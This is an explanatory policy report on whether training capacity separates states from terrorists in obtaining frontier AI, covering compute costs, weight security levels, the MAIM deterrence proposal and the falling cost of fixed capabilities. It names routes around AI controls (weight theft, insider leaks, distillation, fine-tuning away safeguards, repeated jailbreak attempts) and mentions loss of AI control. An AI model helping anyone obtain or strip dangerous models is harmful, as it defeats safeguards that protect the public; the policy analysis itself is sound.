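# Can states, but not terrorists, rebuild the AI they are denied? Training capacity as the dividing line

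## What it takes to have a frontier AI model

A state with skilled engineers and enough computing power can train its own advanced AI model, so a rival that refuses to share one only delays that state. A terrorist group cannot train one and has to depend on a model that someone else trained. Many proposals for restricting access to dangerous AI rest on this difference, because it suggests that guarding models well could stop terrorists altogether but only slow a great power down. Whether the ability to train really separates states from terrorists depends largely on how developers make these models and what they pay for.

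### From data to weights

This report concerns general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT or Claude, which write text and software, answer scientific questions and operate a computer. Each is built on a neural network, a very large web of simple calculating units. Every connection between units has a strength, expressed as a number, and these numbers are the model's weights. Before training, the weights are random and the network produces gibberish. Training adjusts them until the output becomes useful.

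Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the steps in developing a model in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review to which more than 100 experts contributed. Developers first collect and clean text, images and other material, much of it from the internet. In the next step, pretraining, the network processes billions or trillions of examples, for instance by predicting the next word of a passage, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but does not reliably follow instructions.

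Developers then refine the base model by training it on examples of good answers and by applying reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and the training software strengthens whatever led to the good attempts. People can grade the attempts, or a program can if the answer is checkable, as with a sum or a piece of code.

When the European Union drafted its AI Act, pretraining took 90 to 99% of the computing power (compute) used in training, according to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* by the research organisation Epoch AI. Developers now rely much more on reinforcement learning for reasoning and on data that other models generate. This helps outsiders somewhat, because they can apply these later steps to a base model that someone else has published. But an outsider who does this still depends on another developer's pretraining, and has not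 shown that they could build a model without it.

Training produces a file of weights. Running the finished model is called inference, and a single copy needs far fewer chips than training did. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability that exists at the time, so a model can stop being a frontier model within months without changing.

### Chips, people, data and money

Training capacity means having enough of four inputs to produce a model of a given capability from scratch.

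Chips are the most visible input. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a study of what AI independence would cost a country, treats a cluster of 100,000 chips as the working unit of frontier AI in 2026. Such a cluster costs three to five billion dollars and draws roughly 130 to 180 megawatts of power. The largest sites are much bigger. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, credits SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 data center in Memphis with the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common measure. Even with the money, a data center that draws a gigawatt takes about two years to build.

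The staff who develop a frontier AI model can cost nearly as much as the hardware. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a model into research and engineering, which includes writing the code and overseeing the training run. For models of the GPT-4 generation, released in 2023, Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models* attributes 29 to 49% of development cost to research and development staff, 47 to 67% to hardware and 2 to 6% to energy.

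Salaries probably understate the problem for a newcomer. As Woodward and Rogoyski point out, the leading laboratories have built up know-how "which money alone does not buy". One reason to believe them is that AI companies spend most of their compute budgets on research and development, not on training finished models, according to Bengio and colleagues. Much of that money pays for experiments, including failed ones, and the lessons stay with the people who ran them. A latecomer can skip some of this work by reading published papers, but it will have to repeat whatever the laboratories kept to themselves.

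Data is the third input. Training sets have grown about 2.5-fold a year, and the raw material is largely public text that anyone can gather given enough time. Filtering it takes skill, some later stages of training need large-scale human labelling, and developers rarely disclose exactly what data they used. Still, data seems to be the easiest of the four inputs to obtain, especially now that existing models can generate some of it.

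Money buys most of the rest, with the exceptions just given. It also has to buy more every year.

### The rising price of the frontier

Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars in data, compute and talent. They put the compute for a single frontier training run at about $500 million and cited projections of $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. Costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and Epoch AI still reported that rate in November. This growth makes it hard to catch up, because a budget that covers a frontier run one year covers only about a twelfth of one two years later.

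Some published estimates of growth are lower, but they measure slightly different things. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that training costs grew 2.4-fold a year, but it counted from 2016 and so included some slower years. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the hardware cost of the leading systems rose more slowly still, by 1.9-fold a year from 2019 to 2025. Training costs rose faster than hardware costs because developers used each machine for longer on a single run and spent more on researchers.

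Better chips have slowed the growth in training costs. The compute in frontier training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020, compared with 3.5-fold a year for cost, and the largest runs have probably passed 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, which is roughly enough to account for the difference.

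Most of these estimates are amortised, meaning that they charge a training run only for the part of the hardware's working life that it uses. A run can therefore cost $500 million on a cluster worth several billion. Amortised figures are appropriate for a company that will use the same chips to train its next model or serve customers, and for anyone who can rent. But they may understate what the actors that denial is meant to stop would have to spend. A government under export controls, or a group that no cloud company would knowingly accept as a customer, may have to acquire the whole cluster before it can train anything, in which case its first frontier model would cost billions.

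### Copying and the other ways in

All of this expense goes into finding the right weights, and copying them afterwards costs almost nothing. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which for practical purposes are its weights. At one byte each, they would fill 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation to the 1990s, when the United States restricted the export of strong encryption, then largely gave up by 2000 because the knowledge had spread through academic papers and free software. The comparison holds for weights that are already public, but it is weaker for weights that have never left a company's servers, because outsiders would need access to the files to copy them.

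Anyone who has a model's weights can run it on their own or rented machines without the developer monitoring them. They can also retrain it to remove its safeguards. They still have to pay for inference, but the cost can start small and grows with use.

There are therefore several ways to obtain a capability, and most of them avoid the cost of training:

- An actor can train a model from scratch, which takes all four inputs.
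- It can steal the weights, by hacking the developer or by recruiting an insider.
- It can receive a leak, if someone with access passes the weights on or posts them online.
- It can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to use.
- It can rent hosted access, which means using a model that runs on its developer's or a cloud company's machines.
- It can distill a stronger model, which means training a weaker one to imitate the stronger one's outputs.
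- It can accept a model, or the use of one, from a friendly state.

Every route after the first depends on somebody else having already trained a model. Distillation is a partial exception because it involves some training, though it can require little. Bengio and colleagues mention researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one. Distillation still needs a teacher model and a student model that is already fairly capable, and an actor cannot use it alone to move past the frontier.

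The routes also differ in whether anyone can close them again. A company that hosts a model can monitor its customers and cut them off. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Wider international access to one of them returned on 1 July. A hosting site can take down its copy of an open-weight model, which will put off casual users, but nobody can withdraw the copies that people have already downloaded.

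According to the United Nations' *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)*, the Security Council's resolution forbids states to support non-state actors that try to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A government that gave a group an AI model for building such a weapon would seem to breach the resolution. It is much less clear whether giving the group a general-purpose model, with no stated aim, would also breach it.

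### Denial and delay

Denial means keeping an actor from a capability permanently, or for as long as it matters. Delay means the actor gets the capability later than it otherwise would. A long enough delay can have the same effect as denial. If defenders need three years to prepare for a certain kind of attack, a four-year delay protects them as well as denial would.

Satellite navigation is a fair example of delay. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to withhold the service in a crisis. Europe paid for Galileo, Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou, but no terrorist group launched its own satellites. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost of the three systems at tens of billions of dollars.

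What the actor wants matters as much as how long it waits. Some actors want a frontier model because they are competing with others who have one, so their target keeps moving. Others want a fixed capability, such as the ability to guide a novice through an attack, which stays equally dangerous however far the frontier moves. Woodward and Rogoyski write that "a determined state can always build last year's model", but add that this model lags whatever the state's adversaries may field. That lag is a loss for a military rival, but it may not matter to a group planning a single attack if last year's model was already good enough.

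They also say elsewhere in their article that frontier training is out of reach for countries that start with little or no AI capability, so their sentence holds only if "determined" states have chips and engineers as well as willpower. Weaker actors can train more capable models over time, though, because training a model of any fixed capability gets cheaper each year, even as training a frontier model gets more expensive.

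### Who counts as a non-state actor

People on the wrong side of this divide are usually called "non-state actors", a term that covers far more than terrorists. Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State". The United Nations thesaurus entry *Non-State Actors* uses the same definition and cross-references guerrillas, mercenaries, corporations and the private sector.

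Writers on AI policy often use "non-state actors" in a narrower sense. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Chan means individuals, terrorist networks, criminal organisations and "other malicious groups". These are sensible people to worry about, but the list leaves out the non-state actors with the most training capacity. Qi Haotian, replying to Chan in the same collection of essays, notes that private companies often operate at the intersection of state regulation and non-state use, and doubts that a simple division between states and everyone else can work.

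Under the UN's wording, Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI are non-state actors, at least when they are not working under a government's authority, so a rule that kept frontier models from every non-state actor would also take them away from the companies that make them. These companies are among the few organisations that can train frontier models. SpaceXAI's Memphis site has about 550,000 current-generation processors, while the European Union plans about 100,000 for each of its "gigafactories", the public-private computing centers meant to help Europe catch up.

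## The case for denying terrorists but not great powers

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes a detailed case for keeping AI from terrorists while accepting that great powers will have it. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. The paper is mainly about how to stop one country from using superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly every mental task, to dominate the others. Its argument about terrorism relies on its argument about states.

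They do not number their premises. Set out in order, these are roughly:

1. Great powers can get frontier models whatever their rivals do, by training them or by stealing them.
2. Making American models safe from theft by a great power would take years and would drive away many of the foreign researchers on whom American AI companies depend.
3. Terrorists can neither train a frontier model nor steal one, provided that governments and companies guard the chips and the weights.
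4. Threats of retaliation restrain great powers but do not reliably restrain terrorists.
5. Every great power is safer if terrorists lack dangerous AI, so even bitter rivals have a reason to cooperate on this.

If all five premises hold, it more or less follows that the United States should protect its models well enough to keep terrorists out, tolerate China having comparable ones, and rely on threats to stop China from doing anything catastrophic with them. The first premise needs little defence in China's case, since Chinese companies already train models not far behind the frontier, but the other four need more.

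### Deterring states

Hendrycks and colleagues think great powers can already deter one another in AI, much as they do with nuclear weapons. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state that seemed close to an overwhelming lead would frighten its rivals, who could spy on the project, tamper with its training runs, attack the cooling or power supply of its data centers and, if all that failed, bomb them. They argue that such attacks are hard to prevent. Nothing currently protects an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles, and building one deep underground could take three to five times as long.

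A terrorist cell with a stolen model offers no such target. It may be using a few rented machines, nobody may know it exists until it attacks, and its members may not mind dying. The paper itself explains more briefly that rogue actors are less predictable than states, so governments cannot count on influencing their choices and have to limit their capabilities instead.

This argument seems right about terrorists but somewhat too optimistic about states. MAIM threatens projects that aim at a dominant AI. A government that used an ordinary frontier model to hack a rival's power grid would not be running such a project, so only the usual threats of retaliation would deter it. Those threats work badly when the victim cannot tell who attacked. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that AI may make cyberattacks harder to trace, and that this could tempt attackers who expect to escape blame.

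The paper also gives a reason to doubt that great powers will behave cautiously. It warns that officials in a race might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of their own AI if the alternative were falling behind. Leaders willing to take that risk might also bet that a rival's threat of sabotage is a bluff.

### The three levers

To deny AI to terrorists, the paper proposes three kinds of control, which it calls compute security, information security and AI security. Each blocks different ways of obtaining a model.

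Compute security means treating advanced chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence naming the chips and the buyer, and owners would have to report every resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centers, tamper-evident cameras would confirm that the chips were still there, and officials would verify that old ones were disposed of. A chip can also estimate its position from how long signals take to reach it from known landmarks, accurately enough to show which country it is in, and the manufacturer could program it to shut down if it is taken to a country where it isn't allowed.

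All this is aimed at the first route, training from scratch, because a group that cannot collect thousands of chips unnoticed cannot train a frontier model. It does much less against a group that already has the weights, since running a single copy takes far fewer chips. One argument for focusing on chips is that studies have found a correlation of more than 95% between the compute used on a model and its scores on standard tests. This is good evidence that more compute makes better models, but not that a fixed capability will always take the same amount of compute. The policy researcher Helen Toner has objected that the amount keeps falling.

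Chip controls affect great powers as well as terrorists. Hendrycks and his co-authors illustrate smuggling with a hypothetical facility in Singapore that buys chips under a valid licence and reroutes them to China. Hendrycks has said that their focus is on rogue states and non-state actors, but the same inspections would also slow down a great power.

Information security protects model weights and the research ideas behind them from theft and leaks. The authors recommend fairly ordinary measures, such as stronger logins, giving access only to staff who need it, better background checks and programmes to catch disloyal employees. They worry in particular about insiders who would publish weights because they believe everyone should have them. They also want governments to agree not to allow the release of open-weight models that match expert virologists, so that nobody could download the most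 dangerous models. They think a public release may be far worse than theft by a rival superpower, because nobody can reverse it and because terrorists are much more likely than governments to make biological weapons.

AI security consists of safeguards on models that the public can use, and it makes hosted models harder for terrorists to misuse. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and install "circuit breakers" that interrupt it when its internal activity resembles work on weapons. They can also check who their customers are, give virologists more freedom than anonymous users, and ban people who repeatedly try to get around the rules. According to the paper, some systems resisted tens of thousands of attempts before one succeeded. That is impressive, but one success may be enough for a group that needs a single set of instructions.

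Distillation falls between these last two levers. A company can limit how many answers each customer gets, which makes it harder to collect enough to train an imitation of its model. But distillation can work with so few examples that a limit would have to be very tight to stop everyone.

None of the levers stops a government that has a model from giving it to a group it supports, so here the strategy depends on the fifth premise, that governments will not want to do this.

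The authors recommend several layers of control because they expect each to be imperfect, and an attacker who gets through one will probably run into another. They also say that nonproliferation is "not a permanent solution" and that its purpose is to give governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. So even for terrorists, they claim only that controls would cause a delay. They seem to expect the delay to be long enough to be useful, but they do not estimate its length.

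### How much security is enough

The second and third premises depend on how hard it is to steal weights. For *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It listed 38 ways to steal weights or help an attacker do so, including phishing, bribery and armed break-ins. It sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and asked the experts how feasible each method was for each class. It used the answers to define five security levels, each meant to defeat one more class of attacker than the level below.

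| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Modern cloud services, multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, disloyal employees, industrial spies | Tightly controlled access to weights, two independent layers of security |
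| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely separate network, eight independent layers |

Hendrycks and colleagues want security that would defeat well-resourced terrorist organisations and ideological insiders. This is very close to RAND's description of SL3, and Hendrycks has given the goal as SL3 or SL4. There is some evidence of a real gap at that point on the scale, since the experts judged eight of the 38 methods probably infeasible for the three weaker classes of attacker but feasible for at least one of the two stronger ones. RAND cautions, though, that the classes are thresholds on a continuum, and it defines them by an operation's capacity. A government making only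 a casual attempt may therefore belong in the same class as a criminal gang.

The paper calls "superpower-proof" security implausible, and RAND's findings mostly support this. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 "currently not possible" and thought reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Some of the measures could take years.

The authors themselves add the point about losing researchers. They say that Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the research staff at most American AI companies, and that many of the other researchers would struggle to pass a government security check. Excluding all these people would send their skills abroad, and the companies would have to move the remaining staff to an isolated site. RAND does not propose excluding foreigners, but its SL5 calls for protection equivalent to what the United States requires for some of its most secret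 intelligence. It is hard to see how a company could meet that standard without vetting that many of its current researchers would fail.

Still, the experts disagreed a good deal about the higher security levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, others that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. If the first group is right, companies could keep great powers out much more cheaply than the second premise implies. If the second group is right, SL5 is a waste of money. The paper's position between these views is reasonable but could be wrong.

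When RAND wrote, several AI companies had published voluntary policies that promised stricter protection as models became more dangerous. RAND observed that these policies often defined their levels by which attackers the model should be safe from, but the companies had not yet set out concrete plans for achieving this. RAND designed its security levels partly to fill that gap. The argument for terrorist-proof security also sets protection by type of attacker, even where it differs from the companies' policies on which attackers to protect against.

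### The nuclear precedent

Hendrycks and colleagues get much of their confidence from the history of nuclear weapons. A bomb needs fissile material (enriched uranium or plutonium), which is difficult to make. Governments restrict its export, coordinate their rules through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and measure quantities before and after each shipment. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that export controls on fissile material and on the ingredients of chemical and biological weapons have helped keep catastrophes rare.

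They also describe the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which entered into force in 1970, as having united rival powers to keep fissile material out of terrorists' hands. Their second example is the Nunn–Lugar programme, which the United States started after the Soviet Union collapsed to help secure poorly guarded uranium and chemical weapons in Russia. The United States acted out of self-interest, because it was safer if Russia knew where its own uranium was. They hope that the United States and China will come to feel the same way about each other's AI chips.

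Nunn–Lugar is the better of these two examples. One great power helped a recent enemy guard dangerous material without trying to take away that enemy's arsenal, which is very close to the proposal for AI. The treaty fits less well. As Zheng Lefeng points out in a reply to Chan, it was aimed mainly at states and hindered terrorists only indirectly, through decades of export controls, national laws and a shared conviction that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable. Its main division is between five recognised nuclear powers and every other country that signs. Any precedent it sets for AI is for a world in which a few great powers have the technology and most governments do not.

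Zheng also doubts that the nuclear system can transfer directly to AI, because AI is cheap to use, commercially widespread and often beyond effective state oversight. Michael O'Hanlon, in another reply to Chan, adds that computers lack the large, distinctive sites that make arms control easier. This is true of the machines that run a model but much less so of those that train one. Hendrycks and colleagues note that satellites can easily spot undeclared data centers.

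The comparison with uranium therefore works fairly well for chips, which are physical, countable and hard to make. It fails for weights because they can be copied. Unlike a state that gives away uranium, a company that gives away weights still has them, and the recipient can pass on further copies. The paper acknowledges this when it compares a leaked model to a published recipe for a biological weapon. Physical control of material, the part of the nuclear system with the best record, has no equivalent once weights have been released or leaked.

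### Whether rivals share the interest

Chan makes the case for cooperation in more detail. American and Chinese companies develop the vast majority of the top models, and those two countries have the most powerful computing clusters, so an agreement between them would cover most of the field. Chan suggests that the two governments agree on what models should refuse to do in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Otherwise malicious users can go to whichever country's models are less strict. The governments could also exchange information about people who have tried to misuse models, including examples of their prompts, and set up a hotline in case a group attacked one country and made the other look responsible.

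The hotline would be useful whatever kind of model the attackers used, but common rules and shared information work mainly for hosted models and do little against people who have downloaded the weights.

In 2026 the two governments moved some way in this direction. After the Beijing summit in May, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models" (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*). Few official statements endorse the fifth premise more clearly. But Bessent also said that keeping America's lead was of the utmost importance, and that Beijing wanted to talk about guardrails because of that lead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). If so, China may have joined the talks more out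 of worry about the United States than about terrorists.

The commitments that followed in September were less specific. The two countries agreed to hold a regular dialogue and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. Both governments' descriptions of the dialogue, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), refer to exchanging views on "risks and benefits" and do not mention non-state actors. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that President Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Before the next meeting, in November, Bessent expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release.

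MacCarthy and Schonander favor modest talks in which technical experts regularly exchange methods and neither side makes its own precautions conditional on the other's. An earlier attempt, in Geneva in 2024, turned to politics and trade, partly because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials.

They also want to keep limits on open-weight models off the agenda, which is a serious difficulty for the fifth premise. Almost all of China's models are open, because Chinese companies want the world to build on them, and Beijing would see pressure to change this as an attempt to hold China back. American policy has encouraged open models too, for their "geostrategic value". A company that publishes its weights makes them available to terrorists along with everyone else. Both governments may want to keep dangerous AI from terrorists but want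 other things more. They could still agree on the narrow ban Hendrycks and colleagues propose, on models with the skills of an expert virologist, since that would leave most open models alone. But their shared interest has not so far produced any such limit.

### Two reasons for one line

Even if all five premises are true of China and of a terrorist cell, they do not establish where other actors belong, because the argument uses two different tests. The first is whether an actor can train its own model, which determines whether guarding other people's models will keep it from having one. The second is whether threats restrain the actor, which determines how bad it would be if the guarding failed. China passes both tests and a terrorist cell fails both, so the choice of test matters only for actors that pass one and fail the other.

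| | Threats restrain the actor | Threats do not restrain the actor |
|---|---|---|
| **It can train a frontier model** | Denial fails, but deterrence may be enough | Denial fails, and so does deterrence |
| **It cannot train one** | Denial can work, but deterrence might have been enough | Denial can work, and it is needed |

Many governments probably belong in the bottom left. They have territory, armies and leaders who want to stay in power, so threats work on them about as well as on great powers, but they could not train a frontier model. Keeping models from them might succeed, but the argument about terrorists does not justify trying. Qi Haotian, who also replied to Chan, warns that broad restrictions could widen the technology gap between rich and poor countries.

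The top right is the most worrying combination, an actor that can train its own AI and can't be deterred, and the strategy does little against it. Guarding weights doesn't stop an actor that can make its own, and sabotage would require finding the project in time. The best hope is to keep anyone undeterrable from acquiring training capacity, which is the purpose of the chip controls. No known terrorist group can train a frontier model today. But a group that only wants a fixed capability has an easier target, and the cost of reaching it falls every year.

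Hendrycks and colleagues define "rogue actors" as terrorist groups and small pariah states, and they want dangerous models to stay with "responsible states". Their line therefore puts some states on the same side as terrorists. The phrase "small pariah states" combines both tests. Being small makes a state less likely to be able to train a frontier model, and being a pariah suggests that it may behave recklessly. But a state's size does not determine whether it is reckless or responds to threats.

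North Korea's government presumably wants to survive, so it is easier to deter than a terrorist cell, but it is also far better at theft. Hendrycks and colleagues say that it has stolen billions through hacking and cryptocurrency theft, and RAND cites a 2015 allegation that it spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations. A laboratory at SL3 would be ready for a well-funded terrorist group but might well lose its weights to North Korea.

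Whom the policy keeps out therefore depends on the choice between SL3 and SL4, which Hendrycks leaves open. SL3 may be enough to stop terrorists, but companies need at least SL4 to stop pariah states as well. RAND expects SL4 to require significantly greater sacrifices of productivity and convenience than the levels below it.

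## Why a given capability gets cheaper to train

The cost of training a model to any given level of capability has been falling steeply for more than a decade. If it keeps falling, some actors who cannot train a dangerous model now will be able to later, and guarding other people's models will no longer stop them from getting one.

### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, argues that AI policies can aim at two kinds of target. A frontier target concerns the best models at a given time. A government that wants to know how quickly companies are approaching human-level AI, for example, can concentrate on a few enormous computing clusters, since the best models need more compute every year. A fixed-capability target concerns a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack the US power grid or engineer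 smallpox in a garage. The compute needed to reach that level falls every year, so the government has more and more people to watch.

She illustrates the problem with an imaginary history of nuclear weapons, in which advances in bomb design kept reducing how much uranium a small bomb needed and how enriched it had to be. At first, inspectors could manage by tracking large stocks of uranium and big enrichment plants. Eventually the traces of uranium in ordinary soil would be enough for a bomb, and anyone with a large plot of land would be a suspect. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective. AI is developing in roughly this way, though nuclear technology did not.

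This is probably the most damaging criticism of the nuclear analogy, because it applies to chips, where the analogy otherwise works best. Counting chips is useful only if officials know how many are too many, and that number keeps falling for any given capability.

One of Toner's supporting claims is weaker. She says that something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. But a model that fits on a laptop may still have taken thousands of chips to train, and an actor who can't get a model from anyone else has to pay to train one.

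Toner is also a little unfair to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, whom she takes to want nonproliferation indefinitely, although they say it cannot be permanent. She favours limited efforts to postpone the spread of a dangerous capability to give society time to prepare, which she calls an adaptation buffer. She also finds some of their chip controls promising for frontier targets. Export controls could limit how many actors build clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips, though they cannot stop someone from putting eight in a basement. Both sides want delay, and they disagree mainly about how much delay controls can achieve and how much freedom everyone else would lose.

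### Where the savings come from

Training gets cheaper partly because chips improve and partly because developers learn to use them better. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the second cause software progress, meaning better algorithms and data that let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. Examples include the transformer, the network design that replaced older ones in language models, and the reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering.

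Some of the gains come after pretraining. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) describes three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet with nearly identical pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a base model predicts text. They scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's internal capability index. Reinforcement learning can therefore make a model considerably more capable without a better base model.

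Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, put chips and software into one simple model. A developer invests *i* dollars. The state of hardware determines how many operations that money buys, *f_h(i)*, and the state of algorithms determines what performance those operations yield:

performance = *f_a*(*f_h(i)*)

Both functions improve over time, so a fixed budget buys better performance and a given level of performance costs less. For example, training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a nearly fourfold fall each year. Training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in cloud computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price.

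Pilz and his co-authors distinguish an access effect from a performance effect. The access effect is that more actors can afford a given level of performance over time. The performance effect is that every actor, including the richest, gets more performance for its money. A method that lets a small developer build last year's best model also lets a large developer build something better than any existing model. The large developer should therefore reach new capabilities first, even as older ones spread.

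This is fairly good for the small developer's competitors, but it makes it harder to keep a particular capability away from that developer. It also gives defenders some warning, because dangerous capabilities will probably show up first at a few large companies. Those companies can use their better models to build defences, for instance by finding software vulnerabilities before weaker models find them. Pilz and colleagues caution that this may not work in biotechnology, where attackers may have a large advantage even over defenders with better models.

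### How fast the cost falls

If the cost of a capability falls by a factor of *g* each year, then

cost after *t* years = initial cost / *g*^*t*

and the time until it reaches a given budget is the logarithm of (initial cost / budget) divided by the logarithm of *g*. Everything therefore depends on *g*, and estimates of it range from about 3 to about 60.

The low figure comes from a 2024 analysis by Ho, Besiroglu and others, who found that the pretraining compute a language model needed to reach a given performance fell about threefold a year from 2012 to 2023, halving roughly every eight months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two other estimates close to this. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about fourfold a year. Gundlach and colleagues got about threefold from the prices of open models, after dividing out the falling price of hardware.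 This agreement gives the low figure some support, but the 2012 to 2023 data mostly predate reasoning models and leave out gains made after pretraining.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) give a central estimate of about 6 in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single scale of capability. To separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more compute, they compared models within three Meta families (LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1). Models in the same family differ in size but share algorithms and data, so the differences in their scores show how much capability extra compute adds. They then estimated how much less compute newer frontier models needed than older methods would have required.

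There are only three model families, and their results differ. LLaMA implies a fivefold fall each year, LLaMA 2 fourfold and LLaMA 3.1 twentyfold. Ho and his co-authors are suspicious of the last figure but had no strong reason to exclude it, and their full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. They also tracked the models with the most efficient algorithms at each date, whether or not these were the most capable, and got about 9.

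The highest figures come from a more direct method. For each level on an index of ten common tests, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model had. For models released from 2023 to 2025, the compute needed to reach a given level fell 16-fold a year by the median across levels and nearly 60-fold by a weighted average. This method tracks the compute needed to catch up, which is what matters for a fixed capability. But the results for individual levels are very inconsistent, ranging from about twofold a year to about 30,000-fold.

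Inefficient models explain only part of the result. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model and xAI's Grok 3 used a great deal of compute for what they could do, so almost any later model will look efficient next to them. Leaving both out lowers the average to 44 but does not change the median. Other biases are harder to remove. Newer developers may tune their models to well-known tests, and reasoning models move some compute from training to inference, which this method does not count. Even so, threefold a year seems too low an estimate for catching up, and 16-fold may not be far off.

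The high figures are also less applicable to terrorists, because latecomers catch up quickly partly by distilling other people's models or generating training data with them. Ho, Denain and their co-authors excluded distilled models, so their figure of 6 is probably closer to what an actor could achieve alone.

The table shows how long it would take before a group with $10 million, a sum that a wealthy cult might have, could afford to train a capability that costs $500 million to train today. That is roughly what the *International AI Safety Report* estimated for one frontier run in early 2026. The estimates of *g* above cover only compute, so the last column adds the improvement in chips, which Epoch AI estimates at 49% more performance per dollar each year.

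| Yearly fall in compute needed (*g*) | Years until the cost is $10 million | Years if chips also improve |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| 6-fold | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 16-fold | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 60-fold | 1.0 | 0.9 |

A government that plans defences on a ten-year schedule would be too slow under any of these estimates. Even the slowest rate gives a wait of under four years, and multiplying *g* by 20 shortens the wait by only about two and a half years.

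However, the formula can't hold for long. If costs fell sixfold a year, a capability that costs $500 million to train would cost about $8 a decade later, which is implausible. Each capability must require some minimum amount of compute, though nobody knows how much. Costs may also fall more slowly for small developers. According to Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), many new algorithms help a lot in very large training runs but little or not at all in small ones. A group with $10 million would gain less from these algorithms than the frontier companies do.

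### Most Claude models used under 10^26 operations

The starting price may also be lower than $500 million. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, including both pretraining and reinforcement learning. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. Kaplan attributed the low figure to rapid algorithmic progress and said that outsiders had usually overestimated how much compute the models took.

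It is possible to work out roughly what 10^26 operations would cost on rented H100 chips:

- An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Large training runs use only part of that speed. At 40%, each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.
- Dividing 10^26 by 4 × 10^14 gives 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.
- A run of 100 days lasts 2,400 hours, so it would take about 29,000 chips.
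- At an assumed rent of $2 to $3 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $140 million to $210 million.

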